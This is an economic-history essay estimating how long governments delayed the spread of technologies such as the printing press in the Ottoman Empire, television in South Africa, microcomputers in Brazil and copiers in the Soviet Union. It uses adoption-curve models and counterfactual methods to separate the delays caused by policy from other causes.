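# How long states have managed to delay the spread of information technologies at home

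## What counts as delaying a technology, and how can the delay be measured?

Governments have often tried to keep technologies from spreading among their own people. These have included printing presses, televisions, photocopiers, computers, strong encryption, the internet, drones, genetic technologies and, most recently, AI services. In many cases people adopted the technology anyway, but later than people in other countries. Measuring the delay means estimating how much of that lag the policy caused.

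Suppose a government bans satellite dishes in 1990 and drops the ban in 2005, and half of the country's households own a dish by 2012. In the leading country, half of households owned one by 1995. This 17-year gap is the raw lag, the time by which a country trails the leaders, whatever the cause. Part of the lag may come from the ban, which is a domestic restriction, meaning a deliberate policy of the country's own government that limits who may own, make, import or use the technology. Part may come from poverty, if few households could have afforded a dish in 1995, or from low demand, if no channel broadcast in their language. If foreign governments forbade their manufacturers to sell dishes to the country, part of the lag comes from an export control, which is another state's policy.

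The delay is the part of the lag that the domestic restriction caused:

D(p) = t_actual(p) − t_counterfactual(p)

Here p is a level of use, such as half of all households. The first term is the date the country reached that level, and the second is the date it would have reached it without the restriction. If similar countries with no ban reached half of households in 2004, the ban on dishes delayed adoption by about eight years, and the other nine years would have passed even without it.

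Those eight years are a delay in diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through a population once it exists somewhere. Engineers abroad kept improving dishes during the ban, so it did not slow the technology's development worldwide. A country that is a leading producer might slow development a little by restricting its own market, but that effect needs a separate estimate.

The raw lag between countries in using a technology is much easier to compute than the delay a state has caused. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculated how long ago the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as each of up to 185 countries. Around 2000, a third of the countries in their sample used personal computers less than Americans had in 1981, the year IBM introduced its first PC. Most of these lags can have had little to do with bans, since they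 rise closely with the gap in income per head. Even where a state did restrict computers, as the Soviet Union did, the raw lag also reflects foreign export controls and the failings of a planned economy.

Technologies also differ in how long they normally take to spread. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, estimated the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, for 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average is 41 years, but individual technologies range from 117 years for spindles to two for 4G mobile networks, with personal computers at 14 and the internet at six. Adopting the PC 15 years after its invention was therefore ordinary, but a 15-year wait for 4G would need explaining. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*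 (2026). For a service that spreads this fast, even a delay of a few months is large compared with the normal time.

### How a restriction changes the adoption curve

The answer to "how many years?" depends on the level of use at which one asks. Most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users come in, so that the share of users plotted against time makes an S. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

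p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share of people or firms that eventually use the technology. The rate r sets how steeply use climbs, and t0 is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves of this type to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts, and summarized the differences between places by their start, slope and ceiling. A restriction can affect any of these three.

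Take r = 0.5 a year. At 10% of the ceiling there is one user for every nine people still to come; at 50% the two groups are equal. The logarithm of that ratio rises by r each year, so the climb from 10% to 50% takes ln 9 / r, or about 4.4 years, and the climb from 50% to 90% takes the same again. Now let a licensing rule halve r from the moment use reaches 10%. Each stretch takes 8.8 years. The delay is 4.4 years at half the ceiling and 8.8 years at 90% of it, although the rule never changed. (The midpoint t0 moves too, because a slower climb from the same starting point reaches the middle later.)

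A later start, by contrast, delays every level of use equally, so a ban that postpones adoption by five years and has no lasting effect delays each level by five years. A lower ceiling, such as a rule that reserves a device for licensed institutions, causes moderate delays at low levels of use. Use can't rise above the new ceiling while the rule lasts, so the delay at those levels is unlimited. The table gives the delay in years for r = 0.5, with levels of use as shares of the original ceiling.

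| Effect of the restriction | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start five years later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate halved from the 10% mark | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Ceiling halved | 1.6 | 2.2 | never reached | never reached |

Delay can also shrink through catch-up. Once a ban ends, people may adopt the product faster than they would have earlier, because it has become cheaper and better in the meantime. If a country reaches the 10% mark ten years late and then climbs at r = 1 instead of 0.5, its delay falls to 7.8 years at half the ceiling and 5.6 years at 90%. Measuring only the first users would therefore give a delay nearly twice as long as the one the last users experienced.

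The values are realistic. In Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a slope of 1.0 means that a district took four years to go from 12% to 88% of its corn land, and a slope of 0.5 means eight. The same data show how much places can differ for ordinary commercial reasons. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had hybrids on a tenth of their corn land in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, seed companies went first to the biggest markets, and southern farmers stood to gain less per acre. Griliches also mentions obstacles to private seed companies in the Southeast, but they are a small part of the explanation. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30 to 60% because the seed was unprofitable on poor land, a ceiling that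 could be mistaken for the effect of a quota.

The logistic curve describes the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology at all. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies stop following the curve once the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. This matters for restrictions because a state can allow an office one computer in a locked room while preventing it from putting one on every desk, and the office counts as an adopter either way.

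### Why a government would block a useful technology

Blocking a productive technology makes a country poorer, and rulers can normally collect more from a richer one. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that a powerful group should resist an innovation if the innovation threatens its power. An older explanation attributes resistance to economic losers, such as monopolists and craftsmen who would lose income to the new technology. They consider this explanation incomplete. The Luddites, English weavers whom machines had put out of work, lost income but had no power to stop the machines. A group with the power to stop an innovation could instead let it in and tax the proceeds.

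Their model has a monopolist who also controls the state. Blocking a rival's better technology costs C. The monopolist keeps political power with probability q after blocking and with a lower probability s after letting the technology in. Power is worth T in taxes on the citizens. Write Π for the profit from the old technology and G for the tax the monopolist could raise on the new one. Blocking then pays if

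(q − s)T + Π − sG > C

If T = 100, Π = 10, G = 30, C = 5, q = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the left side is 22, and the monopolist blocks the new technology even though it would yield three times as much as the old one. If s rises to 0.9, innovation no longer threatens anyone's position. The left side then falls to −17, and the monopolist lets the technology in and taxes it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, extended the argument to rulers who face competition. Rulers with a real but shaky hold on power are the most likely to block change, because very secure rulers have little to fear from it and rulers under intense competition lose office if they fail to deliver growth. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely, since a backward country is easier to invade.

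Their main historical case is nineteenth-century industrialisation, which they illustrate partly with railways. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of track, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856, compared with 1,357 in the Habsburg Empire and 501 in Russia. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". British and German landowners, whose political position was safer, put up less resistance.

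The authors call these readings speculative, and the track figures are raw lags, which don't separate the effect of policy from other causes such as poverty. Russia's income per head in 1870 was about a third of Britain's, so it would have had fewer railways under any tsar. Poverty explains less in the Habsburg case, because Austria proper was nearly as rich as Germany in 1870, though the rest of the empire was poorer. The emperor's refusal is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show how long it delayed the railways.

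The argument that rulers block technologies because they fear losing office applies well to presses and the internet. Milner (2006) used it in *The Digital Divide* to explain why autocracies went online more slowly than democracies. It applies less well where officials restrict drones for fear of collisions, or gene technologies for fear of harm to health, because governments can impose those restrictions even when rulers aren't afraid of losing office.

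### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Rulers' motives for blocking a technology also make the delay harder to measure. In the 2006 model, rulers are more likely to block where workers have little education and where the elite earns a lot under the existing order. Poor schooling would slow the spread of most technologies even without a ban. A simple comparison of countries that restrict a technology with countries that don't will therefore usually overstate the delay the policy caused, because the restricting countries tend to differ in other ways that lengthen the raw lag.

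Researchers have three common ways to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the restriction. Matching compares the restricted country with unrestricted countries that had similar income, education and other traits. Difference-in-differences compares the change in use in the restricted country, from before the policy to after it, with the change in unrestricted countries over the same years. Synthetic control compares the restricted country with a weighted average of unrestricted ones, with weights chosen so that the average follows the restricted country's level of use over the years before the policy. *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), part of the British government's guidance on evaluation, covers all three.

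Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the policy began. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that this check is reassuring but doesn't prove the assumption, because trends can be parallel before a policy and diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason. For example, if a government bans foreign computers in the same year as it nationalises industry, a later divergence could be due to nationalisation rather than the ban.

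A synthetic country can be useful even when the mix of countries in it looks odd. *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (2026) estimates what Iran's economy would have produced without its long conflict with Western states, using a synthetic Iran made up mostly of Indonesia, Jordan and Vietnam. The weights come from past economic performance, so geography has little effect on them. But the result can depend on technical choices that few readers will notice. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), Pickett, Hill and Cowan ran simulations based on data from Alaska and found that performance varied with how the software ranks the matching variables. The two most popular packages have different defaults for this setting. A close fit before the policy did not reliably identify the better version.

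These methods work best when access differs between countries for a known period and good records exist from before. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) had such a case, because users in some countries got the platform's AI tool before others did. Historical bans rarely meet these conditions. If a state stops a technology at the border, there is no earlier record of its use to match. One substitute is the country's record with older technologies, since Comin and colleagues found that countries late with one technology tend to be late with others, even decades apart. But there are large exceptions. Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea trailed the United States by 36 to 48 years in electricity in 1950 and by at most five years in personal computers in 2002. Using their electricity lag to estimate their computer lag would have given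 an error of more than 30 years.

Circumvention, the use of a restricted technology despite the rule, distorts the other half of the formula, the date when the restricting country reached a given level of use. Smuggled satellite dishes and copied software seldom appear in official figures, so the recorded date is too late and the delay looks too long. Smuggling can also distort the figures for comparison countries, if their imports include goods on the way to the restricting country. For older bans, statistics are thin and there are few similar countries, so the best available estimate is often a wide range of years based on a rough match.

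### What the delay costs

Lost output is the easiest cost of delay for economists to price. If a technology spreads along a logistic curve and K is the share of people who would eventually use it, a pure shift of D years removes an average of K × D years of use per inhabitant. For example, a five-year shift in a technology that 60% of people would eventually use removes an average of three years of use per inhabitant. Multiplying this by the yearly value of use gives a first estimate of the loss per inhabitant. Catch-up shortens the delay at later levels of use but does not restore the output lost in the meantime.

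The C in Acemoglu and Robinson's inequality is the cost of enforcement, which includes inspectors, customs searches, licensing offices, prosecutions and, for networks, filtering equipment. This cost tends to rise as the technology gets smaller and cheaper, and firms that have to prove they comply bear some of it.

Losses of security and health can outweigh both and are harder to measure in money. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 showed how far the country had fallen behind, and Alexander II then began building railways on a large scale. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the earlier policy of restricting railways as protecting the throne while leaving the state more open to military defeat. When the restricted technology is a medicine or a crop, the comparable loss is the illness or hunger it would have prevented.

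Lost freedom cannot be priced, and governments may count it as a gain while citizens count it as a loss. Milner writes that the internet threatened autocrats because it offered people uncensored information, cheap ways to share it and help in organising against the regime. Autocrats faced a dilemma, she adds, because the internet also promised growth on which their legitimacy might depend. A ruler who chooses control restricts the internet in order to keep those abilities from the public, whose loss grows with every year of delay.

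## How long have states kept presses, televisions and foreign computers out altogether?

Muslims in the Ottoman Empire had no printing press of their own until 1727, South Africans had no television service until 1976, and Brazilian companies could not legally buy a foreign microcomputer until the early 1990s. The raw lags were about 280 years, 40 years and three to five years, respectively. The government's role is hardest to establish for printing, the only one of the three cases that suggests a state can hold a technology back for centuries.

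### Did the sultans ban printing?

Johannes Gutenberg introduced printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1480 more than 110 presses were operating in western Europe. In Istanbul, Sultan Ahmed III waited until 1727 to let İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, print in Ottoman Turkish, the court language, which was written in Arabic letters. Müteferrika's first book, a dictionary, came out in 1729. The permission excluded books on religious law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an and the traditions of the Prophet.

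Many histories attribute the gap to two Ottoman decrees. Supposedly, Bayezid II forbade printing on pain of death in the 1480s and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced this claim to early modern Europe and concluded that it began as a rumour. Its earliest source is a French book of 1584 by the priest André Thevet, who cited no document. Blair (2023), summarising the article, notes that Thevet had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Another man sued Thevet for publishing the man's account of a voyage to Brazil without credit. Thevet also wrote of a ban on using printed books, which later writers turned into a ban on printing them.

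Schwartz found only two real decrees on printing, and neither is a ban. One is the 1727 permission to print. In the other, from 1588, Murad III told his officials to leave two Italian merchants alone while they imported books printed in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Belief in a ban was already common when Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the Ottomans as a traveller, enemy and prisoner of war, wrote that it was wrong. He said the Turks did not print because they did not want to ruin the tens of thousands of copyists in Istanbul.

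The absence of the decrees is weak evidence that they were never issued, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Reports from people who lived or travelled in the empire are better evidence for some kind of restriction, and *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) collects several of them. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there could not print in Arabic type. In 1634 the book collector Jacob Roman planned a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, and decided to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it". These witnesses were independent of Thevet, and some wrote before him.

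Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, concludes from the same material that a ban existed in practice, whatever its legal form. The permission of 1727 partly supports this, since it promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". But Müteferrika, who had good reason to present printing as a royal gift, printed the text in his own first book, and Schwartz interprets his use of it as promotion for the new press.

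If there was a rule against Arabic type, officials did not apply it to everyone. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts in Arabic script printed from blocks in the 1690s, either for the treasury or by forgers. From 1706 to 1711, a Christian press in Aleppo, then an Ottoman city, printed religious books in Arabic with movable type. The evidence supports at most an informal restriction, mainly on printing in the languages and script of the Muslim population.

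Other communities in the empire had been printing for more than two centuries by then. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and more followed in Salonica, Edirne, Cairo and elsewhere. An Armenian who had learned the craft in Venice opened a press in 1567. A Greek monk started one in 1627. One of its books attacked French-backed Jesuits, who persuaded the authorities that the press was hostile to Islam, and soldiers destroyed it in January 1628. Sabev found no sign that non-Muslims needed a permit to print for their own people. Istanbul had presses, paper and skilled printers from the 1490s, and Italian printers had shown by 1514 that Arabic type was workable, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain why Muslims did not print.

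### Why a sultan might have kept the press out

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that the famous decrees are doubtful but believe that some severe restriction existed. They explain it by the sultan's wish to protect his tax revenue, whereas in the political-loser argument, he fears losing his office. In their model, the ruler collects a share of the surplus that citizens produce, and this share is larger when people think he is legitimate, because they then pay with less resistance.

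A new technology can have many uses, which the model ranks by a number θ. At θ = 1 nobody uses it, and at θ* people use it in the most productive way. Wider use raises the surplus to S0θ. It also changes the ruler's share to β0e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. The ruler's revenue is the product of the two:

R(θ) = β0 S0 θ e^(γθ)

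A small increase in θ changes revenue by β0S0e^(γθ)(1 + γθ), so revenue rises with wider use as long as 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, revenue rises all the way to the most productive use, and the ruler lets the technology in freely. If γ is below −1, revenue falls from the start, and the ruler shuts the technology out. If γ is between −1 and −1/θ*, the ruler does best by allowing uses up to θ = −1/γ and forbidding the rest.

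Suppose free printing doubles the surplus (θ* = 2). With γ = −0.3, it brings the ruler 48% more revenue than no printing, despite some loss of legitimacy. With γ = −0.8, it brings 10% less than no printing, while a limited licence (θ = 1.25) brings 2% more. With γ = −1.2, free printing brings 40% less, even though the country is twice as rich.

Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing in Arabic script would have made it much harder for the sultan to collect taxes. Religious scholars preached in his name and ruled on which taxes were lawful. Their authority rested on a near-monopoly over learning, which passed from teacher to student largely by recitation, and cheap books would have let people learn without them. Guns had the opposite effect because they strengthened the army, which helped to collect the taxes. The Ottomans met firearms in the 1380s, and their infantry was using them within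 a few decades. The comparison with guns is the best part of the argument because it counts against the old view that the Ottomans simply disliked foreign inventions.

A ban on printing was also easier to enforce in the Ottoman Empire than in Europe. An Ottoman official could see at a glance whether a page was in Arabic letters, while an unwelcome printer in Europe could move to the next state. European rulers also depended less on the church, which by the late thirteenth century had lost much of its power to legitimise them, so they censored particular books but allowed printing to continue. The scribes' guild of Paris managed to keep printing out, but only for 20 years.

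According to this account, the religious hierarchy had lost much of its standing by the 1720s. A few families held the top posts, corruption had spread, and the sultan could turn to provincial notables for support instead. Printing in Arabic letters now posed less of a threat to his revenue, so he licensed it.

Nobody can observe γ, however, and Coşgel and colleagues infer it partly from the policy they want to explain. Evidence that the scholars were hostile is also thin. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* reports recent research that found no unequivocal proof of hostility in the sources, and much support from scholars once the question came up in the eighteenth century. Four scholars oversaw the proofreading at Müteferrika's press. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) points out that most of the people who revived the press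 after his death came from the upper ranks of the religious establishment. The scholars' help after 1727 is compatible with the model, in which their monopoly was already declining by then, but it isn't evidence of what their predecessors thought in 1500.

### How much of the printing lag can a ban explain?

Istanbul's presses printed little even after 1727, which is the strongest evidence against attributing the whole lag to a ban. Müteferrika published 16 or 17 titles before his death in the 1740s, and his press then stood idle for long stretches. Ayalon counts 24 titles and about 13,000 copies for Istanbul from 1727 to 1800, while Coşgel and colleagues count 33 books. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and 15 to 20 million copies in their first five decades.

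Printing grew only in the nineteenth century, and the state led the growth. After the government founded a press for its official newspaper in 1831, six new presses opened within a decade and published 278 books. Cairo became the first Ottoman city with a lasting printing industry. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* traces that industry to government printing from the 1820s and private printing from the 1850s.

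The sultan's licence of 1727 may have held output down, because it gave Müteferrika and his partner exclusive rights and excluded Islamic subjects, a ban that lasted until 1802. But the ban can't account for most of the difference between eighteenth-century output and that of the 1830s, when only 60 of 278 books were religious. The other 218 were on subjects the licence had largely allowed, and they amount to at least six times Istanbul's output in the whole eighteenth century.

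Low demand is a likelier cause. Sabev gives the example of the Medici press in Rome, which in the 1590s printed Arabic editions of Avicenna's medical textbook, a geography and a version of Euclid. A bookseller in Istanbul could not sell the printed Avicenna even for much less than the price of manuscript copies. In the eighteenth century nearly 4,000 copies of the three works were still unsold in Florence. Foreign printers made many errors in Arabic, so distrust of bad editions may partly explain the poor sales. But a Muslim printer in Istanbul would have been selling to many of the same customers.

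There were also few readers. Historians put Ottoman literacy at 2 to 3% around 1800, compared with 10 to 30% in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues point out that low literacy may also have been a result of the lack of printing, since printing makes books cheap and gives people a reason to learn to read. Demand in 1727 may have been low partly because Muslims had gone without presses for so long. If so, the earlier restriction was partly responsible for the slow growth after 1727.

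Iran offers a rough comparison, because Ottoman decrees had no force there. Catholic missionaries brought Arabic type to Isfahan in the late 1620s, and Armenians had a working press in the city from 1636. Yet printing for Muslims began only in 1817 or 1818, about 90 years later than in Istanbul. So a long delay was possible without an Ottoman ban. Iranian clergy and copyists may have resisted printing too, so religious or commercial opposition could still help explain the delay in both countries.

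Arabic type existed by 1514, so a restriction could have delayed the first Muslim press by at most 213 of the 277 years between 1450 and 1727. If no one would have opened a press earlier anyway, it caused no delay. The unsold books and the Iranian case suggest a delay in the lower part of this range, though the travellers' reports make zero unlikely. The restriction probably explains less than half of the lag. It probably explains even less of the lag in large-scale printing, which depended on schools, newspapers and a state that wanted both.

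The long-run harm is just as hard to attribute. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* summarises research comparing literacy on the two sides of the border that divided Romania's territory between the Ottoman and Habsburg empires for centuries. Around 1864, illiteracy was about 20 percentage points higher on the formerly Ottoman side. The gap was 11 points in 1880, 7.5 in 1948 and 2 in 1992, and by 2002 it was negligible. The researchers attribute low literacy in the Ottoman Empire partly to the late adoption of printing.

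That explanation is weak for Romania. Wallachia, which paid tribute to the sultan, had a press from 1508, and the restriction on Arabic letters did not affect books in Cyrillic or Greek. The literacy gap is better evidence of what Ottoman rule as a whole did to schooling. It also shows that such a disadvantage can take well over a century to disappear.

### South Africa without television

The policy is much easier to identify in South Africa, where ministers defended it in parliament for two decades. Visitors to an exhibition in Johannesburg saw television demonstrated in 1936, the year Britain launched its service. South Africa's service opened on 5 January 1976, after more than 130 other countries had one, according to Nixon's *The Devil in the Black Box*. South Africa was the most industrialised country in Africa, so poverty was not the reason for the delay.

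The opposition came from Afrikaner nationalists, whose National Party governed the country and built apartheid. Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible for broadcasting from 1958 to 1968, called television "spiritual dagga", using a local word for cannabis. His ally Piet Meyer ran the state broadcaster, the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), from 1959 to 1981. For most of the 1960s Meyer also chaired the Broederbond, a secret society that greatly influenced government policy.

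Both men feared that television would weaken the separation apartheid was meant to enforce. A small country would have to buy most of its programmes from Britain and America, which would strengthen English against Afrikaans. Advertisers would leave the Afrikaans newspapers on which the language depended. Hertzog also warned that the country "would have to import films showing race mixing", as quoted by TechCentral, a South African news site.

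Nationalists also raised practical objections to television, such as South Africa's mountains, many languages and size. Nixon points out that mountainous Switzerland, multilingual Ethiopia and vast Canada had all managed to introduce it. From 1953 the party also claimed that it was only waiting for the technology to mature. An opponent replied that, by this reasoning, South Africa should have bought no aircraft for years because Concorde was coming.

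The ban needed almost no enforcement. A press or a computer works wherever its owner puts it, but a television set of that period was useless without a transmitter in range, so there were no sets to seize and there was hardly any smuggling to worry about. Transmitters are large, expensive and easy to find. A law of 1949 had already given the SABC responsibility for any future television service, so the government could keep television out of the country by not telling the SABC to start one.

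The policy ended, though slowly, once its main defender was removed. Bevan (2008) recounts that Hertzog lost the broadcasting portfolio in February 1968 and his cabinet seat that August, after falling out with the prime minister, John Vorster. In 1969 South Africans could not watch the moon landing live, as people in much of the world did. The government appointed a commission and in 1971 allowed the SABC to go ahead with television. Test broadcasts began in Johannesburg in May 1975. The national launch came eight years after Hertzog's removal. The government took about three of those years to decide, and building the service took the other five.

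Much of the 40-year raw lag cannot be attributed to apartheid, because television hardly existed anywhere in the 1940s. Neighbouring Rhodesia, a smaller country, had television 15 years before South Africa did. If the National Party had approved a service in 1953, when it began to ask for patience, and had built it in the five years it eventually took, broadcasts would have started around 1958. These two comparisons suggest a delay of roughly 15 to 18 years, nearly all of it due to policy.

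That figure applies to the first broadcast. Ownership of sets was probably delayed less, because the service covered the country from its opening day, whereas many households in countries that started early had waited years for a signal. The ban also did not permanently limit use. Polity's *Propaganda machine to public good* (2026) reports that the SABC drew more than 17 million viewers a day in 2024.

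South Africa's ban on television did the state little harm, but it left the public without the medium for most of a generation. The fears behind the ban proved exaggerated in one respect. The SABC ran the new television service in Afrikaans and English under the same political control as its radio stations, and apartheid lasted until 1994.

### Brazil's reserved market for small computers

Brazil's government wanted its citizens to have computers, as long as Brazilian companies made them. In 1977 the military regime began reserving the small-computer market for domestic firms, and a 1984 law strengthened the policy's legal basis. Foreign companies such as IBM could build mainframes in Brazil, but the rules barred them from the microcomputer market. Local firms copied American designs, first 8-bit machines and later the IBM PC. Fernando Collor campaigned for president on a promise to lift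 the protection by the end of 1992, and began to dismantle it when he took office in 1990.

Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated how far behind these machines were. A plain comparison of prices would mislead, because a computer sold in São Paulo in 1985 might have less memory or a slower processor than one sold in Chicago. They therefore used a hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. Their data came from price lists in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* and covered 513 Brazilian models between October 1984 and July 1992. The equation was, in simplified form:

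ln(price) = constant + effect of the date + effect of the model's age + Σ b × feature + error

The features included memory, disk capacity and type of processor. A 16-bit machine, for example, cost 1.28 times as much as an 8-bit one whose other features were the same. Because the equation accounts for these features, the date effects show how the price of a computer of constant quality changed over time. Luzio and Greenstein then compared the results with a similar study of American prices.

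The lag is the number of years since American buyers could first get the same performance for the same price. Brazilian computers of 1985 matched what Americans could buy in mid-1981. Brazilian computers improved quickly throughout the period, but American ones improved faster. The lag was never less than three years, and by 1990 it had grown to more than five.

To estimate the cost to buyers, Luzio and Greenstein asked how much they would have gained from American prices. Let k be the proportion by which the price would have fallen. Existing buyers save k on every dollar they spend, and lower prices also bring in new purchases. With a price elasticity of demand ε, the gain is approximately:

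gain = spending × k × (1 + εk/2)

They took ε = 1.5 from American data. In 1984 an equivalent American machine cost 53% of the Brazilian price, so k was 0.47. Buyers spent $127 million and lost about $80 million. The table gives the yearly estimates from the 1993 version of the paper.

| Year | American price as share of Brazilian price | Spending on legal Brazilian microcomputers ($ million) | Loss to buyers ($ million) |
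|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 53% | 127 | 80 |
| 1985 | 63% | 384 | 179 |
| 1986 | 70% | 746 | 277 |
| 1987 | 84% | 644 | 112 |
| 1988 | 79% | 279 | 68 |

The total is $716 million, or 33% of what buyers spent. The article published in 1995 has a lower figure, close to 20%, which is safer to use. The price ratios are also less exact than they look, because they are based on official exchange rates that the government froze for months at a time.

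Neither percentage includes the harm to firms that needed computers to make other things. Carmakers, for instance, had to compete abroad while the rules raised the cost of computer-controlled machine tools. Some of what buyers lost went to Brazilian producers as higher income, so the country as a whole lost less than buyers did.

Smuggling divided the market in two. Large companies and public bodies had to obey the law because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals and small firms mostly bought smuggled machines, which were better, and relied on an illegal repair trade. Luzio and Greenstein cite a press estimate that contraband made up 65% of the PC market by 1991. The lag of three to five years therefore applies only to the legal market, which by then may have been about a third of the whole. Buyers of smuggled machines had a shorter delay but faced legal risk and poor service.

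Brazil's lag of three to five years was in how good a computer people could buy for a given price, which is different from a delay in the share of people who owned one. Policy caused most of the lag, since foreign manufacturers were already selling better machines that Brazilians could otherwise have imported. Ordinary tariffs and shipping would still have kept prices somewhat above American levels, so the policy probably caused a little less than the full three to five years.

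Keeping foreign computers out gave Brazil a computer industry of its own. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* ranked the country among the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers, a surprising position for a developing country. Little of the industry survived the end of protection. Local-content rules had forced manufacturers to pay two to five times world prices for components such as transistors and capacitors, and few could compete once buyers had a choice. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

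Prices began falling faster before the import barriers were gone. After Collor won the election, buyers put off purchases because they expected imports, and Brazilian firms closed their least efficient product lines and cut prices. Quality-adjusted dollar prices fell by 4.6% a quarter up to 1990 and by 15% a quarter afterwards. Brazil's lag behind the United States shrank from more than five years to about four.

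## How far did Soviet controls hold back copiers and computers?

The Soviet state wanted copiers and computers for its own offices, laboratories and factories, so it limited who could operate them instead of keeping them out altogether, the way South Africa kept out television. These controls probably delayed ordinary people's access to copiers by 10 to 20 years. Soviet computing in the 1980s was five to ten years or more behind the West, but deliberate control explains only a small part of that lag, perhaps 10 to 30 percent.

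### Typewriters and samizdat

Soviet control of copying machines began with typewriters. Offices and shops had to give the local branch of the KGB, the security police, a sample page from every typewriter they owned, which let the police match an anonymous text to a machine. Mikoyan (2001) describes this system in *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”*. He edited the magazine *Latin America* at a Moscow research institute, and his father Anastas was a leading Soviet statesman.

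The KGB traced an illegal journal to the typewriter of the director's secretary at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations. She had let her son-in-law use it. The journal argued for "socialism with a human face", and only a few dozen copies existed. Five or six young people spent a year in jail for it.

The files were less useful against machines that nobody had registered. The KGB could not trace the typewriter in Mikoyan's home, a gift to his father from an East German factory. *The Chekist Anthology* (Mitrokhin, 2007) describes a hunt for the author of leaflets that appeared in Sverdlovsk on 7 November 1969. Investigators collected 60 copies and worked out that the author had used a foreign portable typewriter. Almost six months later, leaflets from the same typewriter appeared there again.

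Dissidents used typewriters to produce samizdat, self-published writing that included banned novels, open letters and a long-running bulletin on human rights violations. The East German Erika typewriter could make four copies at a time with carbon paper, so a thousand copies of one page took 250 typings, or about 42 hours at ten minutes each. The Xerox 914, an office copier released in the United States in 1959, could have done the same job in under two hours, since it made a copy in under seven seconds, according to Cobb Technologies' *For Your Eyes Only*. But typists could share the work. If a reader retyped each of the four copies, and readers of the new copies did the same, the fifth round would produce 1,024.

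### The Soviet copier and its imported successors

The Soviet Union had a copier before the Xerox 914 existed. The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan describe it in a chapter of *The Red Web* that Keren reprinted as *Free Chapter of The Red Web*. Vladimir Fridkin, a young physicist, could not find a research post because he was Jewish, so he took a job at a small institute for printing technology. There he built a machine from sulphur crystals, a photographic enlarger and a high-current generator. It copied a page using electric charge, without the slow liquid development that photographs needed. A government minister saw it and ordered mass production at a factory in Chisinau, in Soviet Moldova.

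Fridkin moved to the Institute of Crystallography in 1955 and took his copier with him. Colleagues came every day to copy articles from foreign journals. In 1957 a woman from the institute's KGB section told him she had to destroy the machine because his visitors might copy prohibited material. It was broken up and taken to the dump, except for one shiny plate, which the women of the institute hung in their restroom as a mirror.

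The details of this story depend on Fridkin's memory, and his accounts differ. Soldatov and Borogan write that he got the idea from an article by Chester Carlson, the American inventor of xerography. In the IEEE History Center's 2015 interview, *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*, he said he had not known of Carlson's work. He also recalled that manuscripts by Alexander Solzhenitsyn were circulating when the KGB took the copier, although Solzhenitsyn published nothing until 1962.

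The reason Soviet production ended is also uncertain. The Chisinau factory kept making copiers for a few years after 1957, so the KGB was not enforcing a general ban when it destroyed Fridkin's machine. Soldatov and Borogan concede that the factory's copiers were poor but doubt that this was enough reason to stop making them. Fridkin's own explanation in the interview was commercial: within five or six years, American and British engineers had developed much better technology, and in the 1960s the Soviet state bought Xerox machines for the KGB, important government offices and the Academy of Sciences.

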